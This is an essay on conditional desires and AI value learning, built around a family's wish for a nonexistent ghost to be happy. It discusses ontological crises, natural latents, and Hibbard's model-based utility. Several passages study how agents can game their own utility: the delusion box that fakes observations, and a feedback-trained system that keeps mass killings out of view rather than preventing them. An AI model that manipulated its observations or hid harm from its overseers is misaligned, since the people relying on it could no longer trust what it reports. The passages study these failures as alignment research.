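A conditional desire also differs from one that is outweighed. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that a desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on his happiness not leading to something terrible, such as a billion deaths. Chappell objects that he would still want Bob to be happy and regret his unhappiness, but would want to avoid the deaths more. Bradley agreed in a comment that this description was better. Similarly, a family that finds incense too expensive still wants the ghost to be happy.

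Many people have never considered the condition. A child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up takes it for granted that he will still want to be one. Elizabeth Harman has suggested that such a desire is unconditional and that the child hasn't thought it through. In another post, *Theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell prefers the conditional reading because it explains why a child who loses interest in fire engines is no worse off as an adult. That is a theoretical advantage, but it isn't evidence about what the child wanted. It would also be circular to call the desire conditional because leaving it unfulfilled did no harm, and then explain the lack of harm by calling it conditional. It would be better to ask the child. The family is harder to question, because they may have no answer until somebody asks.

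Shaw disputes McDaniel and Bradley's main evidence, which concerns desires that people lose. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and eats anyway so as not to offend his host. It seems wrong to say that his earlier desire was satisfied. If he goes to bed without eating, it also seems wrong to say that it was frustrated. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has several senses. In one sense, Tom's desire was satisfied because he ate. In another, an appetite is satisfied only if it ends in the normal way, which for hunger is by eating, and Tom's ended before he ate. Shaw argues that the apparent contradiction comes from switching between these senses. If Tom goes to bed without eating, Shaw says that the desire did go unsatisfied, which is harder to accept.

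This reply does not settle the ghost case, because the family still wants a happy ghost tonight as much as ever, but there is no ghost. Shaw, like McDaniel and Bradley, sets aside the idea that a proposition might have no truth value. But if Strawson is right, "The ghost is happy" has none. A defender of the standard view could then treat the wish as void without adding a condition to it, just by saying that a desire is frustrated only when its object is false, rather than whenever its object is not true.

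Shaw's distinction does help describe what happens if the family learns the truth and stops caring. The news ends the wish without satisfying it. Wittgenstein argued against Russell that if I want an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch.

### Whether the wish affects the family's welfare

Desire theories of welfare hold that a person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they want. On the simplest version, all of a person's actual desires count, so the absence of a ghost could affect how well the family's lives go.

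The wish is more plausibly void, with no effect on the family's welfare, than frustrated or fulfilled by an empty house. If an empty house frustrated it, the family would be a little worse off every night, however well they slept. If an empty house fulfilled it vacuously, they would be a little better off, and could improve their lives further by wanting every unicorn to be healthy. Both results are hard to believe. *Desires with Presuppositions* suggests that a utilitarian should count fulfilled desires as good, thwarted ones as bad, and cancelled ones as neither.

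The simple theory would have a problem even if the ghost were real. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal illness and wanting her to be cured. They never meet again, and she recovers years later without his knowing. On the simple theory, her recovery makes his life go better, which seems wrong. One response is to count only desires about a person's own life. The ghost's mood would then not affect the family's welfare unless they also wanted something about themselves, such as to be good descendants.

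This restriction is plausible for welfare, but it doesn't remove the ghost from the family's utility function, because that function represents what they prefer, and people often prefer things that don't benefit them. In Shaw's example, Alice wants a David Bowie song at her funeral, and her wish gives her executor some reason to play it after she has died. So even if an empty house left the family neither better nor worse off, they would still have to say how much they prefer an empty house to one with an unhappy ghost.

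Some desires also rest on mistakes. Peter Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Railton avoid such cases by counting what a person would want if they were better informed. Murphy (1999) finds a remarkable consensus on this among desire theorists, despite differences in how they describe the informed person. Sidgwick and Railton require full information, while Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. Only Railton asks what the informed person would want their actual, uninformed self to want, which in Lonnie's case is water.

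The difference between full information and established facts could matter in a haunted house. Full information would include a ghost that left no evidence, but established facts would not. The family's house has no ghost, so under either standard the informed version of the family has no reason to believe in one.

Requiring desires to be informed does less to solve the ghost problem than it first seems. Information would probably end the desire to buy incense for the ghost, since that was only a means to making it happy. But a simple desire theory can also exclude such desires, by counting only what people want for its own sake. *Theorizing about desire* also treats only these ultimate desires as philosophically interesting. The wish for the ghost to be happy could survive full information as "if there is a ghost, I want it to be happy", because learning that there is no ghost doesn't refute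 this. Even an unconditional wish might survive, as many people who don't believe in an afterlife would still like there to be one.

David Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 questioned whether anyone could have the viewpoint that informed-desire theories need. To compare several possible lives fairly, a person would have to know what each was like to live, but getting to know one life can change how the others feel. Someone who had lived as a sceptic might no longer be able to feel the comfort that a believer gets from talking to her dead mother. The family could also reasonably ask why the wishes of people with such different experience should determine what is good for them.

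### The value of a house with no ghost

Let p be the family's probability that there is a ghost in the house, and let c be the utility of a night with no ghost. The family still values a happy ghost at 10 and an unhappy one at 0. If a ghost would be happy with probability h, the expected utility of a night is

p × [h × 10 + (1 − h) × 0] + (1 − p) × c = 10ph + (1 − p)c

The family never needed c before because it was certain that there was a ghost, which made p equal to 1.

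Different wordings of what they value give different answers for c. The table shows the utility of a night under four wordings.

| What the family values | One happy ghost | One unhappy ghost | One of each | No ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total happiness of the ghosts | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 if all ghosts are happy, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 if some ghost is happy, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
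| The average happiness of the ghosts | 10 | 0 | 5 | Undefined |

All four wordings give the same value when there is exactly one ghost. The family has thought only about that case, so its choices and statements so far probably don't show which wording it meant. The total and "some ghost is happy" give the same values throughout the table, but they would differ if there were two happy ghosts, where the total is 20. The average has no value for an empty house, because it divides 0 by 0.

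The total gives c = 0 only because the family's scale puts an unhappy ghost at 0. Suppose they instead score an unhappy ghost at −5 and a happy one at 5. The total for an empty house is still 0, which is now halfway between those scores. Adding 5 to every outcome's score changes none of the family's choices and restores the original 10 and 0, but now c = 5. By using the total on the original scale, the family was assuming that an unhappy ghost is no worse than no ghost.

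A conditional wish limits c to a range but doesn't determine its exact value. Chappell asks how a conditional desire for a happy ghost differs from preferring a happy ghost to an unhappy one. Bradley answers that a desire is "warmer" and more like an urge. Another commenter points out that the preference leaves open how either kind of ghost compares with no ghost, and suggests that someone with the desire would rather have it satisfied than cancelled. That puts c below 10. If the family would also rather have the wish cancelled than frustrated, c is above 0. C also falls between 0 and 10 under the utilitarian proposal that fulfilled desires are good, frustrated ones bad and cancelled ones neutral. It would be 5 if a happy ghost were as good as an unhappy one is bad.

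### Whether to burn the incense

The family can make some decisions without settling on a value for c. Suppose that a stick of incense costs 1 and would make any ghost in the house happy for certain. Without it, a ghost would be happy with probability 0.5. The two expected utilities are:

Without incense: 5p + (1 − p)c

With incense: 10p + (1 − p)c − 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives a gain of 5p − 1, so the incense is worth burning only if p is greater than 0.2. At p = 0.5 the gain is 1.5. At p = 0.1 the family would lose 0.5 on average.

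The value of c makes no difference, because the incense does not affect whether there is a ghost. *The Pointers Problem* argues more generally that an agent never has to compute its whole utility function. It only has to know how utility changes with the variables its actions can influence. This helps even a family that cares about average happiness. The family can't calculate an expected utility if one of the outcomes has no value, but it can see that in a house with no ghost, the only effect of burning incense is the cost of 1.

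It is tempting to avoid the question of existence by assuming that there is a ghost and asking what would be best for it. On that assumption, the incense raises the expected utility from 5 to 10 at a cost of 1, for a gain of 4 whatever p is. The mistake is that the family pays for the incense whether or not there is a ghost, but gets the benefit only if there is one. If there is a ghost the family gains 4, and if there is none it loses 1, so the average gain is

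4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

The comparison with a conditional bet helps explain the mistake. When a bet is called off, the bettor gets the stake back. If the incense seller refunded buyers whose houses had no ghosts, the average gain would be 4p, and the incense would be worth buying whenever p is above 0. Ordinary incense sellers don't give such refunds, so a conditional wish can be void even though the money spent on it is gone.

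The family made the same mistake in their earlier calculations, which left out the possibility that the house was empty. They valued a candle at 1 because it raised the chance that the ghost was happy from 0.5 to 0.6. If the probability of a ghost is 0.3, the candle is worth only 0.3.

The record of nights will not help the family choose p. Their repaired model predicts quiet nights at the same rate as both versions of the house without a ghost, so Bayes' rule leaves p unchanged, even after a thousand nights. The repaired model also makes incense less attractive, because a ghost that is already happy on 70% of nights has less to gain. The average gain falls to 3p − 1, so incense is worth burning only if p is greater than one third.

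The family should be willing to pay for better evidence about the ghost. With the original figures and p = 0.3, buying incense straight away gains 0.5 on average. If the family could first find out for certain whether there is a ghost, it would buy incense only if there were one, and would gain 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average. It should therefore pay up to the difference, 0.7, to find out. This figure does not depend on c either.

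The result depends on how much the family cares. If it valued a happy ghost at 10,000, the average gain from incense would be 5,000p − 1, so it would break even at a probability of one in 5,000. A family that cares this much has to be careful about very small probabilities, since it probably can't learn from experience whether p is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

### When an act could bring a ghost into existence

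Other decisions depend directly on c. Suppose the family knows a free rite that is said to invite the dead into a house. They think that performing it would raise the probability of a ghost from 0.05 to 0.15. A ghost would be happy with probability 0.5, so it would be worth 5 on average. The gain from the rite is

[0.15 × 5 + 0.85c] − [0.05 × 5 + 0.95c] = 0.1 × (5 − c)

If c is 0, the family gains 0.5 from the rite and should perform it. If c is 10, they lose 0.5 and should not perform it, or should even pay a little for an exorcism. The family that wants some ghost to be happy and the family that wants all ghosts to be happy would agree about incense but disagree about the rite.

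The rite has to affect whether there is a ghost, not just whether the family believes in one. Suppose a séance has a one in three chance of producing signs that would raise the probability of a ghost to 0.15, and a two in three chance of showing that there is none. The average probability afterwards is still 0.05, because the séance doesn't affect whether there is a ghost. So c cancels again, and the séance is worth holding only if the result might improve a later decision.

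People with conditional wishes want any ghost to be happy but don't care whether there are any, so they might say that the rite is neutral. Jan Narveson took a similar view of people in 1973, writing that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Setting c = 5 makes the family indifferent to the rite as described. However, if the ghost were certain to be happy, the gain would be 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 0.5, so they would no longer be indifferent.

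No value of c makes the family neutral about both kinds of ghost. c is 10 if an empty house is exactly as good as one with a happy ghost, and 0 if it is exactly as good as one with an unhappy ghost. Accepting both would mean that a happy ghost is no better than an unhappy one. John Broome raises this problem in *Weighing Lives* (2004) against the idea that adding people to the world is neutral. A defender of neutrality can reply that the family has no preference between an empty house and a haunted one because it cannot compare them, which is different from finding them equally good. This reply is coherent, but it means no single utility function represents everything the family wants.

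### Observations, estimates and states of a model

We might try to avoid c by defining utility over something that certainly exists, such as the noise in the house or the family's beliefs. Hibbard (2012) considers this choice for artificial agents in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He writes that an agent would ideally calculate utility from the actual state of its environment, but it has access only to its own observations and actions. He compares agents that value their observations with agents that value states of a model they have learned. We could also value the estimates themselves, so that success means believing that the ghost is happy.

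We can compare the three definitions using the family's original model, in which the ghost certainly exists. The table shows the average utility the family expects when choosing what to do. In the first trick, the family lines the walls with felt and remembers doing so. In the second, it lines them and then takes a drug to forget. In the third, it becomes certain that the ghost is happy by taking a pill.

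| Utility depends on | Ordinary night | Felt, remembered | Felt, forgotten | Pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the night is quiet | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| The family's later estimate | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| The ghost's mood in the model | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of these tricks would make a ghost happier. Defining utility over observations still rewards using the felt, because felt guarantees silence. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an artificial version of this problem, the *delusion box*, which lets an agent alter what it observes.

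Hibbard summarises their argument and notes that it is not a complete proof. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can get without using the box, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.5, as for a family that scores quiet nights as 1 and noisy ones as 0, using the box is better when P is above two thirds. An agent that explores its surroundings can become almost certain that the box exists, so it will eventually use it.

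Defining utility over estimates solves part of this problem. A family that remembers the felt knows that silence is no longer evidence, so its estimate stays at 5. Honest listening doesn't raise the average estimate either, because the estimate is 8 after a quiet night and 2 after a noisy one, and these are equally likely in the model. Only a trick that damages the family's memory or judgement can raise the average, and this definition rewards such tricks. It also gives the family a motive to fit its belief in the ghost to its value of c, by keeping the belief if c = 0 and losing it if c = 10.

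A helper who works from people's estimates can deceive them unintentionally. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures show mass graves, but cannot object to killings that the pictures leave out, so the system may conclude that the person mainly wants to keep mass killings out of the news. *The pointers problem distilled*, a summary of the essay, warns that a system relying only on human feedback would treat suffering as acceptable if people could not see it.

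In Hibbard's own proposal, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the states of that model. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight while he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. Since he wants them to be well, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

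The agent cannot observe these states directly, so it averages over them. If h is its history of observations and actions, q its model, and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

where the sum covers every possible z. After a quiet night in the household, this gives 8, the same as the family's estimate. The difference is that h includes the agent's actions, and the agent uses its current model to judge what those actions would do. A plan to line the walls and forget about it therefore gets a 5, because the agent can already see that the silence would be its own doing.

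Hibbard gives two small examples. In the first, an agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it matches a hidden on-off variable, which copies the value another variable had one step earlier. The agent can see that other variable unless it uses a delusion box, which replaces what it sees. It doesn't use the box because its guesses would get worse. In the second example, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches can predict three values in every four and guess the remaining one, for an average utility of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it kept using the box, it would average 0.5.

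Hibbard acknowledges that these examples do not prove that all such agents avoid deceiving themselves. The agents keep observing because their environments are partly random. In a completely predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation. Hibbard also proves that an agent will not rewrite its utility function to reward delusion, but he assumes that the agent judges each rewrite by its present utility function, changes only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that its environment cannot read or alter.

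The proposal handles uncertainty about existence less well. In the version Hibbard uses for his examples, the agent adopts the single most probable model. Suppose a model with a ghost has probability 0.3 and a model without one has probability 0.7. The agent adopts the model without a ghost and refuses the incense, although the expected gain, 5p − 1, is 0.5. If the ghost model had probability 0.6 instead, the agent would adopt it and expect a gain of 4, when the correct figure is 2. Averaging over both models would correct this, but the agent would then need a utility for the model without a ghost, which raises the question of c again.

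Connecting the utility function to the model is also a problem. The designer has to write the function before the agent has learned anything, so the function must describe what to look for. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard accepts that a description may match nothing, or several things, and that the agent may then fail or keep searching. He expects that designers will avoid this if they know enough about the physical world. That is reasonable for John Smith, but designers can be confident about what exists and still be wrong, as the family was about what was in its house.

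Observations and estimates always have true values, since each night is either quiet or noisy and the family has some degree of belief. The ghost's mood has a true value only if something in the house corresponds to it. In version B, an agent told to look for the ghost's mood would find nothing that matches. In version A, the warmth of the pipes would match a loose enough description, and the agent might run the boiler all night even though the family wanted to comfort the dead.

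## Translating a utility function into a better model of the world

The family's utility function assigns 10 to a happy ghost and 0 to an unhappy one. Suppose that in version A a plumber opens the wall, and the family adopts a better model whose states are warm pipes and cold pipes. The old function assigns no value to either. Any agent that replaces its model can face this problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls it an ontological crisis. The paper's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, and therefore on how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out which quantum states count as the right temperature before it can plan.

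### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. Both the state and the observation can be partly random. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities Tˣ for each action x, and a table A that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

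The translation is a map φ from the new states to the old ones. It is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

where the sum covers every old state r. The map runs from new to old because the agent needs a utility for every state it now believes in.

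Any φ produces a utility function, so the method needs a way to choose φ. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should be close to a one-to-one match.

To make "nearly" precise, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. The agent can start from a new state, use φ to find the corresponding old state, let the old model predict the result of an action, and use φ⁻¹ to carry that prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to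 minimise the total mismatch:

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the starting states, and each product of tables is applied from right to left. The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words rather than his printed formula, which has an extra map in each term and would require multiplying tables of incompatible sizes.

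### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the four places are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

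His program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. It stopped at several different solutions, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

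The new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle place is split almost evenly between the two old middle places. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

This test is easy because the agent can see the right end, so matching the observations is enough to pair the last places in the two corridors, whatever happens in between. The middle of the corridor is a harder test. If the agent moves right from new place 2, it reaches place 3, but the old model, with the program's maps, predicts place 4 with probability 0.715 and place 3 with only 0.283. De Blanc observes that going from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true at the ends, but an agent that starts in the new middle place returns to it with probability only 0.276.

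The even split measures how well an old description fits a place that the old model left out. If the agent's goal had been to stand in old place 2, the translated utility would be 1 in new place 2 and 0.503 in new place 3. The 0.503 is not the probability of anything in the corridor, because an agent in new place 3 knows exactly where it is.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. He expects that in practice a programmer would define utility in one model and have it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility for every model it considers possible and could average over them. Hibbard's approach does not allow this because it uses only the single most probable model.

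### Warm pipes and a happy ghost

In version A, the family's repaired model and the plumber's model each have two states, with the same probabilities. The ghost is happy on 70% of nights in the family's model, and the pipes are warm on 70% of nights in the plumber's. In both models, the chance of quiet is 0.8 on those nights and 0.2 on the rest. If φ sends warm pipes to a happy ghost with probability a, the family's model predicts quiet on a warm night with probability 0.2 + 0.6a. The plumber's model gives 0.8, so a must be 1. By the same calculation, φ sends cold pipes to an unhappy ghost, and the total mismatch is 0.

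The translated utility is therefore 10 for a night with warm pipes and 0 for a night with cold ones. If insulation keeps the pipes warm on 90% of nights instead of 70%, the average utility rises from 7 to 9, and the family should pay up to 2 a night for it. Putting felt on the walls is worth nothing, because it stops the noise without warming the pipes.

If the family objects that a ghost doesn't care about insulation, de Blanc's method can take account of this, because the mismatch it measures includes what each model predicts after each action. Suppose the family can either insulate the pipes or leave them alone. The old model predicts a happy ghost on 70% of nights either way, while the new one predicts warm pipes on 70% of nights without insulation and 90% with it. No map now fits perfectly. The best one sends warm pipes to a happy ghost with probability about 0.85 and cold pipes to a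 happy ghost with probability about 0.07. Insulation is then worth about 1.6 a night instead of 2. This lowers the most the family should pay for insulation, but it should still buy it for the sake of the ghost's happiness.

Whether this is a success depends on what the family wanted. Someone might call it one by comparing it to the case of the agent with the temperature goal. That agent was wrong about atoms, but its designers would still want it to heat the room, so they would welcome a method that found the quantum states that behave as warmth did in the old model. For the ghost, the same method finds a real thing that behaves as the ghost's happiness was supposed to behave, and gives the family a reason to look after it.

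But the family wanted somebody to be happy, and nobody is. This problem arises because the method ignores the names of the states. The family's model contains two states, how often each occurs, and how each affects the noise, so feelings come in only through the word "happy". A family that wanted a contented ancestor and a family that wanted the house to be in good order could write down identical tables. The method would then give both of them insulated pipes, which mistranslates what the first family wanted.

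A more detailed old model would help. If the family wrote down that a grandchild's visit cheers the ghost up and an insult upsets it, the pipes would be a much worse fit. But the method would still return whichever map fit best, however poor the fit.

In Version B, the new model has only one state, a house that is quiet on 62% of nights, and φ must map this state to the old model's states. The mismatch is smallest when φ assigns probability 0.7 to a happy ghost and 0.3 to an unhappy one, since that reproduces the 62%. The translated utility is then 7 on every night, so candles, incense and insulation are worthless, which is sensible. But the method also sets c, the missing value of a house with no ghost, to 7 without any input from the family.

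An agent could in principle use the remaining mismatch as a sign that nothing corresponds to the ghost. In version B the mismatch is about 0.44 (using natural logarithms), because a single state cannot reproduce the difference between happy and unhappy nights. De Blanc gives no threshold above which an agent should stop translating. A threshold would not help in version A, where the simplest tables match perfectly even though there is no ghost.

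### A fixed model that every hypothesis must fit

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a different approach in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. She notes that its central question closely resembles de Blanc's, except that in de Blanc's version an agent changes its own model, while in Wentworth's an AI system translates from a person's model. In her view, Wentworth's essay leaves out that people learn. Someone who is still learning has a prior, a range of hypotheses with a probability for each, rather than a single fixed model that might turn out to be wrong. Their utility function has to apply to all of these hypotheses from the start.

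Kosoy begins with what she calls an ontological model. It has a set of states, and each state has a reward, which is its contribution to utility. The model is deliberately loose. For each state and action, it specifies a set of permitted probability distributions over what happens next, instead of a single one. Every hypothesis in the prior then has its own, more detailed states, together with an interpretation map ι that sends each of them to a state of the ontological model. What the hypothesis predicts must lie within what the ontological model permits. The reward of a detailed state s is the reward of the state that it maps to:

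reward(s) = r(ι(s))

The ontological model never changes. It has to be loose because otherwise it would already settle what the agent is supposed to learn.

For the household, the ontological model might include a ghost that is either happy or unhappy each night, with rewards of 10 and 0. A happy ghost makes a quiet night at least 70% probable, and an unhappy one makes it at most 30% probable. The model does not specify the share of happy nights. The plumber's account of version A fits this model if warm pipes map to a happy ghost and cold pipes to an unhappy one. The reverse map does not fit, because nights with warm pipes are quiet too often for an unhappy ghost. Insulation is again worth 2 a night.

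A world without ghosts is harder to include in the prior. In version B every night is quiet with probability 0.62, too low for a happy ghost and too high for an unhappy one. The hypothesis therefore has no interpretation map and is left out of the prior, so the family could never come to believe it, however many walls they opened. Describing the house with two states, "tonight is quiet" and "tonight is noisy", would let the hypothesis in, because the first state makes quiet certain and the second rules it out. But the family would then be rewarded for silence, so putting felt on the walls would count as making the ghost happy.

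The natural fix is to add a third state, "no ghost", which permits any amount of noise and has its own reward. The family has to set this reward before it learns anything, so Kosoy's approach still requires choosing c. However, it makes explicit a choice that is implicit in de Blanc's method.

With the third state added, the plumber's account can enter the prior as two hypotheses. One maps warm pipes to a happy ghost, and the other maps both warm and cold pipes to "no ghost". If the family gives the first a probability of w and the second the rest, insulation is worth 2w a night. The hypotheses make identical predictions, so no observation will ever change w. Kosoy acknowledges that her approach leaves open what an agent can learn when hypotheses are indistinguishable in this way. The difficulty here is that w reflects how willing the family is to count pipes as a ghost. It is not a probability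 about the house, because the plumber has already described the house completely.

The next step is to pass the utility function to a helper. Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI system should use the person's prior as well as their utility function, so that relying on it is rational from the person's point of view. But if the person already acts nearly optimally on that prior, it is unclear how the system could do better. She answers that the system can observe and act in different ways, including by using a computer to consider more hypotheses. A plumber with a thermometer could help the family in the same way, as long as the family's prior allowed for a house without a ghost.

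### Values that depend only on what could be observed

Kosoy's earlier *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* explains why a reward can be impossible to pursue. In its example, one of two actions always leads to the better of two hidden states, but the agent doesn't know which action it is and can never learn, because the two states look identical. Kosoy compares this with someone who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not the monster exists. By contrast, someone in Dominica who donates to fight malaria in Africa may never see the result, but could in principle find out.

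She therefore defines reward over what she calls instrumental states. Two situations are the same instrumental state if every possible course of action would lead to the same observations with the same probabilities in both. Such a reward function applies automatically to any model, and for every such function some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The experiment may do damage, however. In one of her examples, an agent that wants paperclips inside a closed box can open a shutter to look, but opening it causes machinery in the box to ruin the paperclips.

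On this definition, the family could not prefer a happy ghost to warm pipes that behaved identically. The definition would also give a definite answer for version B. Kosoy requires the reward of a mixture of states to be the average of their rewards, weighted by their shares of the mixture, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between them. If the family's actions have the same effects in both models, a night in version B is indistinguishable from a night on which the ghost is happy with probability 0.7. Its reward must therefore be 7, as it is under de Blanc's method. Kosoy doubted that this method would meet her requirement in general, but it does here.

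Both methods reach 7 by assuming that the chance of a quiet night is all that matters about the house, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A family that would rather have a real ghost than a perfect imitation will reject this assumption, but no experiment could help it satisfy that preference.

### Natural latents

De Blanc and Kosoy look for a translation between particular models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable will translate into another agent's model, even without knowing what that model contains.

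In a thought experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of observations. They may explain those observations with completely different latent variables, but each agent's latent must fully account for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

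She can do so if her latent Λ meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Each part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting them. Measuring any moderately large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can infer almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of a distant one.

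The guarantee holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, Alice's latent can be read off from either part, so it belongs to what they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. If both agents use natural latents, each can work out the other's.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone.

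Few variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors. They measure how far a variable falls short of redundancy by the average uncertainty, in bits of entropy, that remains about Λ after someone has seen one part. An unseen flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

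### Testing the ghost's mood

This test requires two observations per night, so X₁ is the noise and X₂ is the kitchen floor, which feels warm on 90% of nights when the pipes are warm and 10% when they are cold. In version A, the family can extend its ghost model so that the ghost's mood affects the floor the way the pipes' temperature does. The mood then meets the mediation condition, because among nights with the same mood, knowing the noise doesn't help the family predict whether the floor is warm.

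It fails redundancy. The table shows how much uncertainty about the mood remains after different observations. The last two rows assume that the mood stays the same across all the nights, with a 70% chance of being happy.

| What the family has observed | Remaining uncertainty about the mood (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| The noise on one night | 0.65 |
| The kitchen floor on one night | 0.43 |
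| The noise on three nights | 0.37 |
| The noise on fifty nights | Less than 0.0001 |

With one night's noise and one reading of the floor, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the error it allows is larger than the 0.88 bits of uncertainty the family started with. A neighbour could predict both observations perfectly well with the noise as his only latent variable, and nobody could work out the ghost's mood from the noise alone.

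Failing the test does not rule out a translation. In the plumber's model, the warmth of the pipes matches the nightly mood exactly, but the family has no guarantee that every good model of the house will contain such a variable.

The result changes if the hidden state lasts. Suppose the pipes stay either warm or cold for a season of 100 nights. The family can treat the first fifty nights as X₁ and the last fifty as X₂. About forty nights in each half will be quiet if the pipes are warm, and about ten if they are cold, so either half reveals the state almost for certain. The mood for the season is now very nearly a natural latent, and anyone whose model predicts the same nights and explains the connection between the two halves must have a variable that determines the mood. The theorem therefore guarantees that the mood can be translated into warmth, though it doesn't show that the warmth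 is a mood.

A latent can pass the test even when there is no hidden state. In version B, suppose nobody yet knows how often the house is quiet. Two batches of 500 nights will give nearly the same rate, and the batches are independent once the rate is known. If the rate is rounded coarsely enough, it is a natural latent for the same reason as the bias of a die, another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. The family's share of happy nights is this rate on a different scale, so it is also a natural latent. A carpenter who believes the noises come only from timbers and wind could still calculate the ghost's general cheerfulness and agree with the family to two decimal places.

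Wentworth and Lorell claim only that such variables translate between models, and the theorem proves this. It does not settle whether the ghost's happiness has a true value, because two models can share a variable that summarises the record without corresponding to anyone's feelings.

The theorem also requires agreement only about the observations in X₁ and X₂. The family and the plumber could agree about every ordinary night but disagree about what insulation would do, which is what matters when the family decides what to buy.

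### Results and tests since 2025

*Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, an essay from November 2025, uses the theorem to recommend that agents build their goals, as well as their beliefs, on concepts that will keep working as they learn more. A designer choosing a goal for a new agent could follow this advice, but it does not help the family, because they already care about a ghost.

Another 2025 paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior*, is about learning what people want when their concepts differ from those in the model a designer has specified for them. The specified model can still cover the person's if some linear translation, which expresses each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the model's features, agrees with the person's beliefs about what they observe. De Blanc's method also uses beliefs about observations to constrain the translation. In version A, warmth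 would satisfy this constraint as a translation of happiness if the family's beliefs concerned only the noise.

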